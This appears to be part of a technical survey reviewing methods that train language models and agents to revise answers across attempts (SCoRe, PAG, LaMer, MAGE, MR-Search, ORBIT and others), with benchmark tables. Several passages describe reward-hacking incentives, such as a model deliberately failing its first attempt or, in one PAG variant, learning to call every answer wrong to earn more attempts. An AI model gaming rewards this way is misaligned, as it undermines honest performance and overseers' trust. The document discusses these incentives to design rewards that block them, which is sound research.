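Fresh first attempts mattered most. Without them, almost all of the gain from correction disappeared, even though the first attempt was as good as before. This agrees with the earlier finding that practice correcting an old model's mistakes doesn't carry over to new ones. Stored attempts can still be a useful supplement. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues mixed in first attempts from the original model to give the trained model more mistakes to practice correcting.

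The evidence for the bonus is weaker. Removing it lowered second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. The model trained without it still had a positive correction gain, so Stage I had already done much to prevent collapse.

The most demanding comparison for SCoRe is with a model trained by RL on single attempts. That model got 61.8% of problems right on its first attempt, and a user could stop there without asking for a revision. SCoRe got 64.4% right on its second attempt, so its two attempts beat one attempt with ordinary RL by 2.6 points, or 13 problems. SCoRe's first attempt was slightly worse than the single-attempt model's.

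### Revising or sampling again

A second attempt takes about as much compute as another independent one, so correction should also be compared with voting. Kumar and colleagues let the SCoRe model write 32 solutions per MATH problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points over a single solution. Writing 16 solutions, correcting each one and then taking a majority vote raised it by 10.5 points. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite for models that were only prompted to revise. However, both votes used the SCoRe model. A vote over 32 solutions from the model trained on single attempts would have been a harder test, since that model's first answers were better.

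Further rounds of correction add much less. The two-state model from the section on prompting gives an optimistic forecast. SCoRe's first attempts were right on 60.0% of problems and wrong on 40.0%. Its second attempts fixed 5.8% of all problems, so p = 5.8/40.0 = 0.145, and spoiled 1.4%, so q = 1.4/60.0 ≈ 0.023. The model's limiting accuracy is therefore 0.145/0.168, or about 86%, compared with 24% before training. If p and q stayed constant, accuracy would be about 68% on the third attempt and 81% on the tenth.

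When Kumar and colleagues let the model make ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off. They had trained this model on just one round of correction, and they suggest that later rounds involve kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The answers it fixes first are also probably the easiest to fix, so p would fall from round to round.

Kumar and colleagues extended the training to three attempts with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They split Stage I into two parts. The first trains the second attempt while holding the first attempt in place, and the second trains the third attempt while holding the first two in place. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

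| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Stage I, second attempt trained | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Stage I, third attempt trained | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Stage I worked as intended, and two corrections raised accuracy from 16.6% to 23.2%. After Stage II, the model reached nearly the same accuracy on its first attempt and gained only one point from correction. The final model is better overall, but it now did in one attempt most of what it had learned to do over three. On Functional MATH, a variant of the benchmark, correction still raised accuracy from 23.4% to 25.6%.

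### Replications on open models

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares SCoRe with ordinary RL over two attempts. The official SCoRe code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version. They also tested their own method, PAG, which is explained below. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH's 500 test problems, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, first | Llama 3 8B, final | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | Qwen2.5-1.5B, final |
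|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| RL on single attempts | 32.4 | 32.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary RL, two attempts | 33.3 | 35.4 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

In the replication, SCoRe did no better than ordinary RL over two attempts. The collapse recurred under ordinary RL, where the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply, and SCoRe slowed the fall. But ordinary RL still produced a gain of about two points on each model, so a model that rarely changes its answer can still benefit from the few changes it makes. The replication doesn't refute the original result, because it used a different RL algorithm and much smaller models than Gemini, and it came from researchers with a competing method to promote. It does suggest that SCoRe's two stages aren't always needed.

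Stage I can fail completely on even weaker revisers. When Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming problems, the divergence of the first attempt from the original model exploded and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to the model nearly always copying its first program as its second, so that the reward pushes the copied text to change while the penalty pushes it to stay the same.

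They tested this explanation by first fine-tuning the model on second attempts from Gemini, to teach it to write a different second program. Stage I then trained normally, even with β₂ at 0.25. SCoRe therefore seems to need a model that already changes its answers, even if it changes them badly.

Their alternative, CoCoS, drops Stage I. Its reward is the second attempt's score minus half the first attempt's score, and it scores each program by the share of unit tests passed instead of as right or wrong. The model sees no test results between attempts. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second, correcting wrong programs on 11.0% of the problems and breaking correct ones on 1.8%. With right-or-wrong scoring, the second attempt reached 51.2%.

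The benefit varied widely between models. With CoCoS, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B gained 12.2 points, from 48.2% to 60.4%, while Llama-3.2-1B gained only 2.2, from 57.2% to 59.4%. Training only DeepSeek-Coder's second attempt produced a larger gain of 19.0 points, from 36.4% to 55.4%, but the final accuracy was lower than with CoCoS. Cho and colleagues didn't compare CoCoS with RL on single attempts, so their results don't show how much of the final accuracy a model could have reached without correcting its answers.

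Tang and colleagues separated the two attempts in another way. In their first stage, the model writes one program and then eight revisions of it, and GRPO compares the revisions with one another. Every revision starts from the same program, so the model can't gain by making that first program worse. With this training, revision improved 14.4% of charts, up from 3.4%, though it made 8.4% worse. A second stage trained both attempts together, much as in SCoRe.

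Their finished model scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 on its second, on a 100-point scale for matching the original chart's text, colors, layout and chart type. A model trained with RL on single attempts scored 84.3 on its first attempt. Four attempts brought the score to 86.5.

A simpler remedy for copying is to reward the model for trying a different answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the second attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that differs from the first, and 0 for repeating a wrong answer. Repeating a right answer still earns the full reward, and the first attempt's reward depends only on its own correctness.

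### Training verification and revision together

A model trained with SCoRe always writes a second attempt and never has to state whether the first was right. PAG makes that judgment a separate step. The model answers, then writes a verification that ends in a verdict, and revises only if the verdict is that the answer is wrong. During training, each correct answer and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. After training, the model still relies on its own verdict to decide whether to revise.

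Jiang and colleagues found that two details of PAG were essential. First, the model revises only when it judges its answer wrong. When they made it revise after every verification, it soon stopped changing its answers, as under ordinary RL. Second, each step gets credit only for its own reward. When they let the reward for later attempts flow back to the verification, the model learned to call every answer wrong. This resembles the incentive to fail first, because calling even a correct answer wrong gives the model another attempt, and the verification step gets some of the credit if that attempt succeeds. PAG also uses SCoRe's bonus, which added 0.5 points to Qwen2.5-1.5B's final accuracy when combined with a change to how the trainer scaled the advantages, but nothing without that change.

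After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged 81.7% of its own answers, up from 30.3%. Part of this improvement must come from learning to give a readable verdict. Before training, the model recognized 52.9% of its right answers and only 4.4% of its wrong ones. If it had always given a verdict, it would have judged 95.6% of its wrong answers correct but only 52.9% of its right ones, which is much worse than chance.

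The trained model recognized 65.8% of its wrong answers and wrongly rejected 8.8% of its right ones. Since 62.2% of its first answers were right, it correctly flagged about 25% of all problems for revision, but its final accuracy rose by only 3.0 points. Even if it had spoiled every right answer it rejected, it would have repaired at most about a third of the wrong answers it flagged. So this model had more trouble fixing errors than finding them, the opposite of what Kamoi and colleagues had concluded about prompted models.

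With PAG, writing eight solutions and giving each a chance of correction was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 independent solutions, although these counts exclude the text of the verifications. Training on up to four attempts instead of two raised accuracy after eight attempts by one point.

Other methods teach the sequence of answering and checking before RL begins. *S²R* (2025) fine-tunes a model on sequences of up to four attempts, each followed by a verification, and takes the failed attempts from the model's own answers. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) builds its initial training examples from pairs of wrong and right answers, and shows the model the right answer when it writes the verification. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses RL to train a model to judge its own answers, but not to revise them. This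 training either comes before the training to write answers or alternates with it.

### Keeping a right answer under challenge

SCoRe's largest effect on MATH was to stop the model from abandoning right answers after a neutral request to revise. Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether models also keep right answers when given an argument against them. They gave models a first answer and an argument against it by another model, Gemini-3.8-flash, and counted the cases in which exactly one of the two was right. SCoRe did not make Qwen3-8B any better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The model kept the right answer against a wrong argument 30.6% of the time before training and 26.9% after, and it accepted correct arguments 97.0% of the time before and 98.4% after.

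The test puts SCoRe at a disadvantage compared with its original set-up, because SCoRe never shows the model an argument and because Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen for 250 steps, compared with 3,000 for Gemini on MATH.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, trains on such arguments directly. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context and without seeing the correct answer, argues against that answer, whether or not the answer is right. It returns to the first context and gives a verdict on the argument and a final answer. The trainer rewards right answers and correct verdicts, and subtracts 0.5 if the model abandons a right answer or refuses a valid correction. It never rewards the argument, so training doesn't encourage objections that are easy to dismiss.

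The reward also removes the advantage of deliberately getting the first answer wrong. A right first answer earns 1. A right final answer normally earns another 1, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Two right answers therefore earn at least 2 in total, and a deliberate failure can earn at most 2.

After this training, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against Gemini's wrong arguments 78.0% of the time, but it accepted correct arguments only 73.4% of the time. The average of the two rates rose from 63.8% to 75.7%, so the model hadn't simply become less likely to change its answers. Its first answers were 55.6% accurate, about the same as SCoRe's 55.3%.

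## Reinforcement learning over repeated episodes

When a model revises a mathematics answer after SCoRe training, its only new information is its own first attempt. An agent that acts in an environment can learn more from a failure. In MineSweeper, a player who opens a cell containing a mine loses the game but learns where that mine is, and can avoid it if the game restarts with the mines in the same places.

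Ordinary RL doesn't train agents to use information from earlier episodes. It runs many separate episodes of each task and rewards each one for its own outcome. The agent usually learns a fixed strategy, which it may repeat after it fails. Several methods since late 2025 instead train agents over trials, each a series of episodes of the same task. The agent can see what happened in earlier episodes of the trial, and early episodes get credit for later success.

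### Meta-reinforcement learning

This approach is a form of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent to learn from trial and error. It has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent changes its behavior from one episode of a trial to the next. In the outer loop, the trainer updates the weights after each batch of trials to improve the inner loop. The trials cover many tasks, so memorizing one solution doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the inner loop runs.

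Researchers introduced a version of reinforcement learning over repeated episodes in 2016. They used recurrent neural networks, whose internal state carried information from one episode to the next. A language model can keep that information in its prompt.

Crediting early episodes with later success changes what the agent should do in them. Suppose an agent has two episodes to find an object in a house and deliver it. If it guesses the most likely room, it succeeds 30% of the time in each episode, and it learns nothing from a failed guess. If it spends the first episode searching every room, it always fails that episode but succeeds 90% of the time in the second.

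If only success in the first episode is rewarded, guessing earns 0.3 on average and looking around earns 0. If the first episode also gets credit for success in the second, multiplied by a discount γ, and the trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds, guessing earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3γ on average and looking around earns 0.9γ. Looking around is then better whenever γ is above about 0.43. At γ = 0.6, for example, it earns 0.54 and guessing earns 0.43.

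### How LaMer works

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method that applies meta-RL to language-model agents.

1. The agent runs an episode of the task.
2. If the episode succeeds, the trial ends.
3. If it fails, the program shows the agent the record of the episode, states that the task was not completed, and asks for a reflection. The agent writes down what went wrong and a new plan.
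4. The environment returns to the same starting state. The program adds the reflection and the record to the prompt, and the agent tries again.
5. The trial stops after three episodes, whether or not the agent has succeeded.

LaMer's loop closely follows Reflexion's, but LaMer also uses the results to update the model's weights. Both methods depend on a success signal from outside the model. In LaMer, this signal ends the trial during both training and use, so the agent retries only after a known failure and can never replace a success with a failure.

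For an action at step t of episode n, the return combines the rewards from the rest of that episode with the discounted rewards of later episodes:

$$G_t^{(n)}=\sum_{l\ge t}\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,l-t}\,r_l^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here r_l^(n) is the reward at step l of episode n, and g_0^(m) is the total reward of episode m, discounted back to its first step. The factor γ_step lowers the credit for slow success within an episode, and γ_traj lowers it for success in a later episode. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ_traj to 0.6. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discount within episodes, the credit is:

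| First success | Credit to episode 1 | Credit to episode 2 | Credit to episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In episode 1 | 1 | – | – |
| In episode 2 | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| In episode 3 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trainer compares these credits across eight trials of the same task. If the average credit for a first episode is 0.3, a failed first episode followed by a success has an advantage of +0.3, and its actions become more likely. Single-episode RL would never reinforce a failed episode. The method can't distinguish a first episode that supplied useful information from one that was followed by a lucky success, so it relies on many trials to average out the luck.

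The agent has no incentive to fail on purpose, because immediate success earns 1 and success one episode later earns only 0.6. SCoRe's bonus required separate credit for each attempt to prevent deliberate failure. If γ_traj were 1, the first episode would get the same credit for success in any of the three episodes, so the agent would have no incentive to succeed sooner.

A discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop, while 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper. This makes sense because a failed game of MineSweeper reveals hidden information about the board, whereas a Sokoban player can see the whole board from the start.

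### Results on games and shopping

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with several single-episode RL methods. The strongest of these single-episode methods was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. LaMer also used GiGPO as its optimizer, so the two differed mainly in LaMer's training over trials. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three episodes. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of tasks failed in the first episode that the agent solved in a later one.

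| Task | Training | One | Two | Three | Failures later solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 4 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 23 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 6 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 54 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 7 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 66 |

Most of the training methods in earlier sections improved the first attempt more than the correction, but LaMer did the reverse. It lowered first-episode success by 7.9 points on MineSweeper and 5.6 on Webshop, but was far ahead by the third episode. A user who can try only once would do better with GiGPO on those two tasks.

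The GiGPO agent in the table couldn't see its earlier episodes. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same records and reflections as LaMer, its three-episode score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer leads this fairer baseline by 8.0 points on Sokoban, 14.0 on MineSweeper and 15.1 on Webshop. The agent trained on single episodes therefore made little use of the added information in its prompt.

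Part of LaMer's lead may come from varying its actions rather than from learning within the trial. Jiang and colleagues sampled several episodes of each task and measured how much they differed. The untrained model's episodes varied most, the RL agent's had become much more alike, and LaMer's fell in between. An agent that varies its actions will solve more tasks in three tries even if it remembers nothing. Running LaMer's agent with an empty memory in every episode would show how much of the gain depends on memory, but the paper doesn't report that test.

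The pattern also changed with the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban puzzles in the first episode and 20.3% within three, while GiGPO went from 5.9% to 6.3%. LaMer led by 11.7 points after the first episode and 14.0 after the third, so its training had mainly produced a better first attempt. On MineSweeper, with the same base model, LaMer improved from 47.7% to 65.6% over the three episodes, while GiGPO improved from 39.1% to 42.2%.

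### New tasks, memory and cost

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained the agent on four kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and tested it on two others. LaMer completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for single-episode RL, and 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%.

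On the four familiar kinds of chore, the average success rate was 83.3% with RL and 94.4% with LaMer. LaMer gained more percentage points on the new chores, but RL had failed more often there, leaving more room for improvement. LaMer removed about a third of RL's failures on the new chores and two thirds on the familiar ones. The new chores take place in the same sort of house with similar actions, so this is a modest test of generalization. Jiang and colleagues also made Sokoban harder by adding boxes and MineSweeper harder by adding mines. Both agents got worse, but at the hardest settings LaMer still led by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

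They also varied what the agent could see of its earlier episodes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within three episodes.

| In the prompt | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of earlier episodes only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone worked best on every task, probably because they are shorter and more focused. On Sokoban, the version with records alone scored almost ten points below GiGPO, which had no memory, so the long records seem to have hurt performance.

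The reflections didn't have to be well reasoned. In a published MineSweeper example, the trained agent recommends opening a cell because it touches no open cells, then says the same cell touches an open cell showing a 2. LaMer trains the reflection on the reward from the next episode, so text that leads to success becomes more likely even if its reasoning is poor. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses the same split of ALFWorld chores to train a separate model that only writes reflections, an approach covered in "Rewarding the reflection between attempts".

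For each update, LaMer ran up to 24 episodes, in eight trials of up to three each, and the RL baselines ran 24 separate episodes. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes in a trial must run one after another, while separate episodes can run in parallel.

### MAGE: rewarding the improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept the trials and reflections but changed the reward. If R_n is the reward for episode n, the agent receives the improvement over the previous episode, R_n − R_{n−1}, with R_0 set to zero. Over a trial of three episodes, the intermediate rewards cancel:

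$$(R_1-0)+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3.$$

Maximizing the total improvement is therefore the same as maximizing the last episode's reward. Succeeding or failing in the first two episodes doesn't itself change the total, so the agent can use them entirely for exploration.

This holds only without a discount, and Yang and colleagues used a discount of 0.6 between episodes when they calculated returns. If the discount works as in LaMer, the return from the start of the trial is

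$$R_1+0.6\,(R_2-R_1)+0.36\,(R_3-R_2)=0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3.$$

LaMer weights the three episodes 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so MAGE gives late success much more relative weight, though immediate success still counts. The formula printed in the MAGE paper counts the third episode's improvement twice, which would make the weights 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. Success in the second episode would then slightly reduce the credit for the first.

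MAGE's rewards differ from LaMer's because MAGE gives a failure −10 and defines a trial as a fixed number of episodes. If every failure earned 0 and a trial ended at the first success, the reward before each success would always be 0, and the two methods' rewards would be identical. A fixed number of episodes makes sense in competitive games, where the agent can use early rounds to study an opponent. Yang and colleagues trained their agent against a range of opponents in tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker, without telling it which opponent it faced.

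They used Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, while Jiang and colleagues used the direct mode, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table. The table below gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once by the final episode.

| | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 41.4 |
| LaMer | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| MAGE | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 67.2 |

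On Webshop, MAGE's score rose from 66.4% in the first episode to 100% by the fifth. On Sokoban, it rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. On ALFWorld, which allows ten episodes, MAGE's score is much closer to LaMer's. All the scores are consistent with a test set of 128 tasks, which would put MAGE ahead by two tasks on ALFWorld.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of MAGE with LaMer's kind of reward. It did well on ALFWorld, but on Webshop it improved by only about 0.8 points over the episodes, whereas Jiang and colleagues had measured an improvement of 21.3 points there with the same kind of reward. The size of this gap suggests that the training set-up matters at least as much as the choice between the two rewards.

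### MR-Search: trying again without knowing the result

In LaMer and Reflexion, the agent stops when it receives a success signal, but someone who asks a factual question usually can't provide one. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent called MR-Search for this situation. In each episode, the agent searches a copy of Wikipedia and gives an answer. The program then prompts it to reflect, search for more information and answer again.

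The program sends the same request whether the answer was right or wrong. During training, a checker compares every answer with the correct one and rewards exact matches, but the agent never sees the result. In use there is no checker, and the third answer normally counts as final. MR-Search can detect a wrong answer only from what it finds or notices in the next search, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one, which a LaMer agent can't do.

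In one published example, the agent was asked for the year an Australian state government created a department that merged with another in 2013. It first answered 2015, the year a different department began. When prompted to reflect, it checked the merger, found that it had the wrong department, and corrected its answer to 2002. In other examples, it kept a correct answer despite being prompted for another one.

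For each question, training runs five trials. The program compares each episode's reward with the average for the same episode in the other four trials:

$$\tilde r_{i,n}=r_{i,n}-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}r_{j,n},\qquad A_{i,n}=\sum_{n'\ge n}\gamma^{\,n'-n}\,\tilde r_{i,n'}.$$

Here i is the trial and n the episode. The advantage A adds up the differences from the current episode onwards, normally with no discount (γ = 1). Before the comparison with other trials, the first episode scores 2 if a wrong answer is followed by two right ones, and 3 if all three answers are right. Training therefore rewards using the first episode to gather evidence for later answers, but it rewards being right from the start more.

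Xiao and colleagues compared MR-Search with Search-R1, which uses RL on single episodes, on seven question sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, MR-Search averaged 46.0% and Search-R1 42.1%. With Qwen2.5-3B, they averaged 41.4% and 34.7%. The researchers compared MR-Search's third answer with Search-R1's only answer, so MR-Search could search up to three times as much. The main results also don't include scores for MR-Search's first answers, so they don't show how much of its lead comes from correction.

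A separate test gives better evidence that the agent learned to use its extra episodes. Xiao and colleagues gave Search-R1 the same requests to reflect, and in another condition took a majority vote over its separate answers. The requests barely helped, and MR-Search beat both versions. MR-Search's accuracy also kept rising when they allowed it more episodes than the three used in training.

Crediting each episode for later answers also seems to help. When γ was set to 0, so that each episode was rewarded only for its own answer, the 7B model's average fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. The same table lists Search-R1 at 43.5%, although its average in the main results is 42.1%. Against the higher figure, MR-Search's lead is 2.5 points instead of 3.9, and it shrinks to 0.3 points when γ is 0.

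Xiao and colleagues also tried giving no reward for the first two answers, so that the agent could use those episodes only to explore. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of harder questions that need longer searches, but lowered the average on the seven ordinary sets from 46.0% to 44.2%. Pure exploration is probably wasteful when a few searches are enough to find the answer.

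### Tests by other researchers

Two groups ran LaMer as a baseline for their own methods and got weaker results than Jiang and colleagues had. In the *MAGE* experiments, LaMer scored below GiGPO on Sokoban and Webshop even after all its episodes. *RetroAgent* (2026) tested LaMer on Qwen2.5-7B and reported the following percentages of tasks solved in one episode.

| | ALFWorld | Webshop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
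|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LaMer | 82.3 | 61.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 |

LaMer scored below GiGPO on all four tasks, though the GiGPO scores come from earlier papers. It scored above GRPO on two tasks and below it on the other two. A low first-episode score doesn't contradict the original results, since LaMer is meant to do better in later episodes.

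The same study's results for repeated attempts are a more serious challenge. Its GRPO agent solved 66.9% of Webshop tasks in one attempt, 87.8% within two and 97.1% within three, without any memory of its earlier attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, three attempts would be expected to solve 96.4%. Trying again was therefore enough to solve nearly all the tasks. The GRPO agent trained by Jiang and colleagues had improved only from 72.9% to 73.0% over three attempts, so it almost always failed the same tasks.

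The two GRPO agents used different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But LaMer's large lead on Webshop clearly depended on a baseline that repeated itself. LaMer would have had little room to improve on an agent whose attempts varied more. RetroAgent's own method, which adds rewards and a memory based on reflections, led GRPO by 15.4 points after one attempt and by only 1.9 after three.

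*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing two copies of an agent after a failed episode. One copy updates its memory before it retries, and the other retries the same number of times with its memory unchanged. Both start from the same failed episode, so any difference between them comes from the update.

### Larger models and unfamiliar games

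The best evidence that meta-RL can teach a general skill comes from *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games: rock-paper-scissors, MineSweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on two games it had never played: Maze, where the player sees only the neighboring squares, and Mastermind, where the player has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

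ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. It gives the model the full record of its earlier episodes and never prompts it to reflect. Every trial has three episodes, even if the first succeeds, and the reward is the number of successes. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in the trial, so training doesn't assign separate credit to each episode.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage success rate in the third episode. The RL baseline trained on the same five games, one episode at a time.

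| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 27 |
| Single-episode RL | 45 | 21 |
| ORBIT | 55 | 59 |

These success rates cover the third episode alone, so unlike the share of tasks solved at least once, they don't rise automatically with more tries. On both games, the ORBIT model's success rate rose from episode to episode, while the RL model's levelled off or fell. Repeated guessing can't explain the ORBIT model's improvement, although some of the third-episode successes may repeat a route or sequence that had already worked.

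Better exploration explains only part of the result. After a failed first episode in Maze, the untrained model visited an average of 1.64 new squares in the second, the RL model 4.11 and the ORBIT model 4.69, so single-episode training had already produced most of the increase. The models probably differed more in how well they used what they had found. In one maze, after two failures, the ORBIT model wrote in its reasoning that it had gone up from its current square before, and went right instead. Lin and colleagues describe such reflection as spontaneous, but their prompt told the model to use information from earlier episodes.

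Lin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The gains grew with model size, mostly in the third episode. First-episode results improved much less, and the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse there than a smaller one, which fits a strategy of exploring first. Averaged over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model. However, for the size comparison, Lin and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its third-episode success on the test games, which favors ORBIT.

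A model with 14 billion parameters is still small. Longer trials are also difficult because the record of every episode has to fit in the prompt. The Qwen3 models had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, which limited ORBIT to three episodes. LaMer's results with reflections alone suggest one way around this limit, since a reflection is much shorter than a full record.

Changing an agent's instructions can also improve how it learns between episodes. *Meta-TTL* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better set of written instructions on how to learn from earlier episodes. One resulting instruction is that when the agent repeats a mistake, the model should check whether the agent ignored the earlier advice before giving it again. The search cost about $30 to $70 in model usage per benchmark and needed no GPU training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares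 storing experience in the prompt with updating the weights after deployment, and suggests that RL can improve how agents use the experience they keep.

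## Rewarding the reflection between attempts

LaMer trains an agent's reflections but also rewards the agent's actions, so its results don't isolate the effect of better reflections. Some methods train only the advice that a model writes after a failure. Advice may carry over to other problems better than answers do. For example, "check that you used every number" might help with the next number puzzle, whereas the solution to the last one won't.

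### Reflect, Retry, Reward

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. A model attempts a task, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model is told so and writes a short explanation meant to help it do better next time. It then retries the task with this reflection in its context. If the retry succeeds, GRPO makes the reflection more likely. The trainer sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero, so neither answer earns any reward.

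One of the tasks is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine numbers such as 4, 73, 4 and 23 to make 76. Suppose it answers 4 × (23 − 4), which equals 76 but leaves out the 73. The checker rejects this, because a correct answer uses every number once. The model writes "I have to use all four numbers" and then finds 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). The update makes that sentence more likely after such a failure, but it doesn't directly change the probability of the equation. (The attempts and the reflection are invented.)

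The other task is function calling, in which the model picks one of up to eight software tools and fills in its parameters exactly. Bensal and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each only on problems it had failed at least once. As in LaMer, the model retries only after a failure. The table gives accuracy in percent on new problems, and its last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of failed first attempts that succeeded on the retry.

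| Task and model | Before: first | Before: second | After: first | After: second | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 3 → 8 |
| Functions, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 9 → 18 |
| Functions, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 17 → 20 |
| Functions, Phi-3.5-mini | 47.5 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 5 → 7 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 4 → 16 |
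| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 18.8 | 29.0 | 33.9 | 47.3 | 13 → 20 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 | 9 → 15 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 2 → 10 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 1 → 5 |
| Countdown, Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 38.6 | 7 → 8 |

Training raised second-attempt accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 on Countdown. Most of this came from better first attempts, which improved by 7.8 and 12.3 points. The gain from the first attempt to the second grew less, from 3.5 to 4.7 points on function calling and from 4.8 to 8.6 on Countdown, but every model corrected a larger share of its failures after training.

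### How first attempts improved without a reward

The same weights produce reflections and answers, so training a model on one also affects the other. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflection improved the models' reasoning in general. Their tests for loss of other abilities count against this, because better general reasoning should have raised the mathematics scores, and those scores didn't rise. The training did little damage, however. Most scores on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag (a commonsense test) changed by less than a point, and the largest losses were 2.1 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, both for Qwen2.5-7B.

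The models' errors suggest a narrower explanation, that they learned the rules of the task. Qwen2.5-1.5B used numbers it hadn't been given in 73.7% of its first Countdown attempts before training and 34.3% after. Equations that used only the given numbers but missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. On function calling, Qwen2-1.5B picked the wrong tool less often after training, but its rate of parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. A reflection such as "use only the numbers given" applies to every puzzle, and a model that becomes more likely to write this rule may also become more likely to follow it. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this explanation, since after training it missed the target far less often but used wrong numbers more often.

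The model can also solve the puzzle while reflecting and copy the solution into its retry. Rewarding the reflection then trains the model on a correct solution, much as STaR does, and nothing in the reward prevents this. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier study that used prompts alone, removed the answers from most of its reflections before the retry. In the example Bensal and colleagues published, training made the reflection shorter and more general, so copied solutions probably don't fully explain the improvement.

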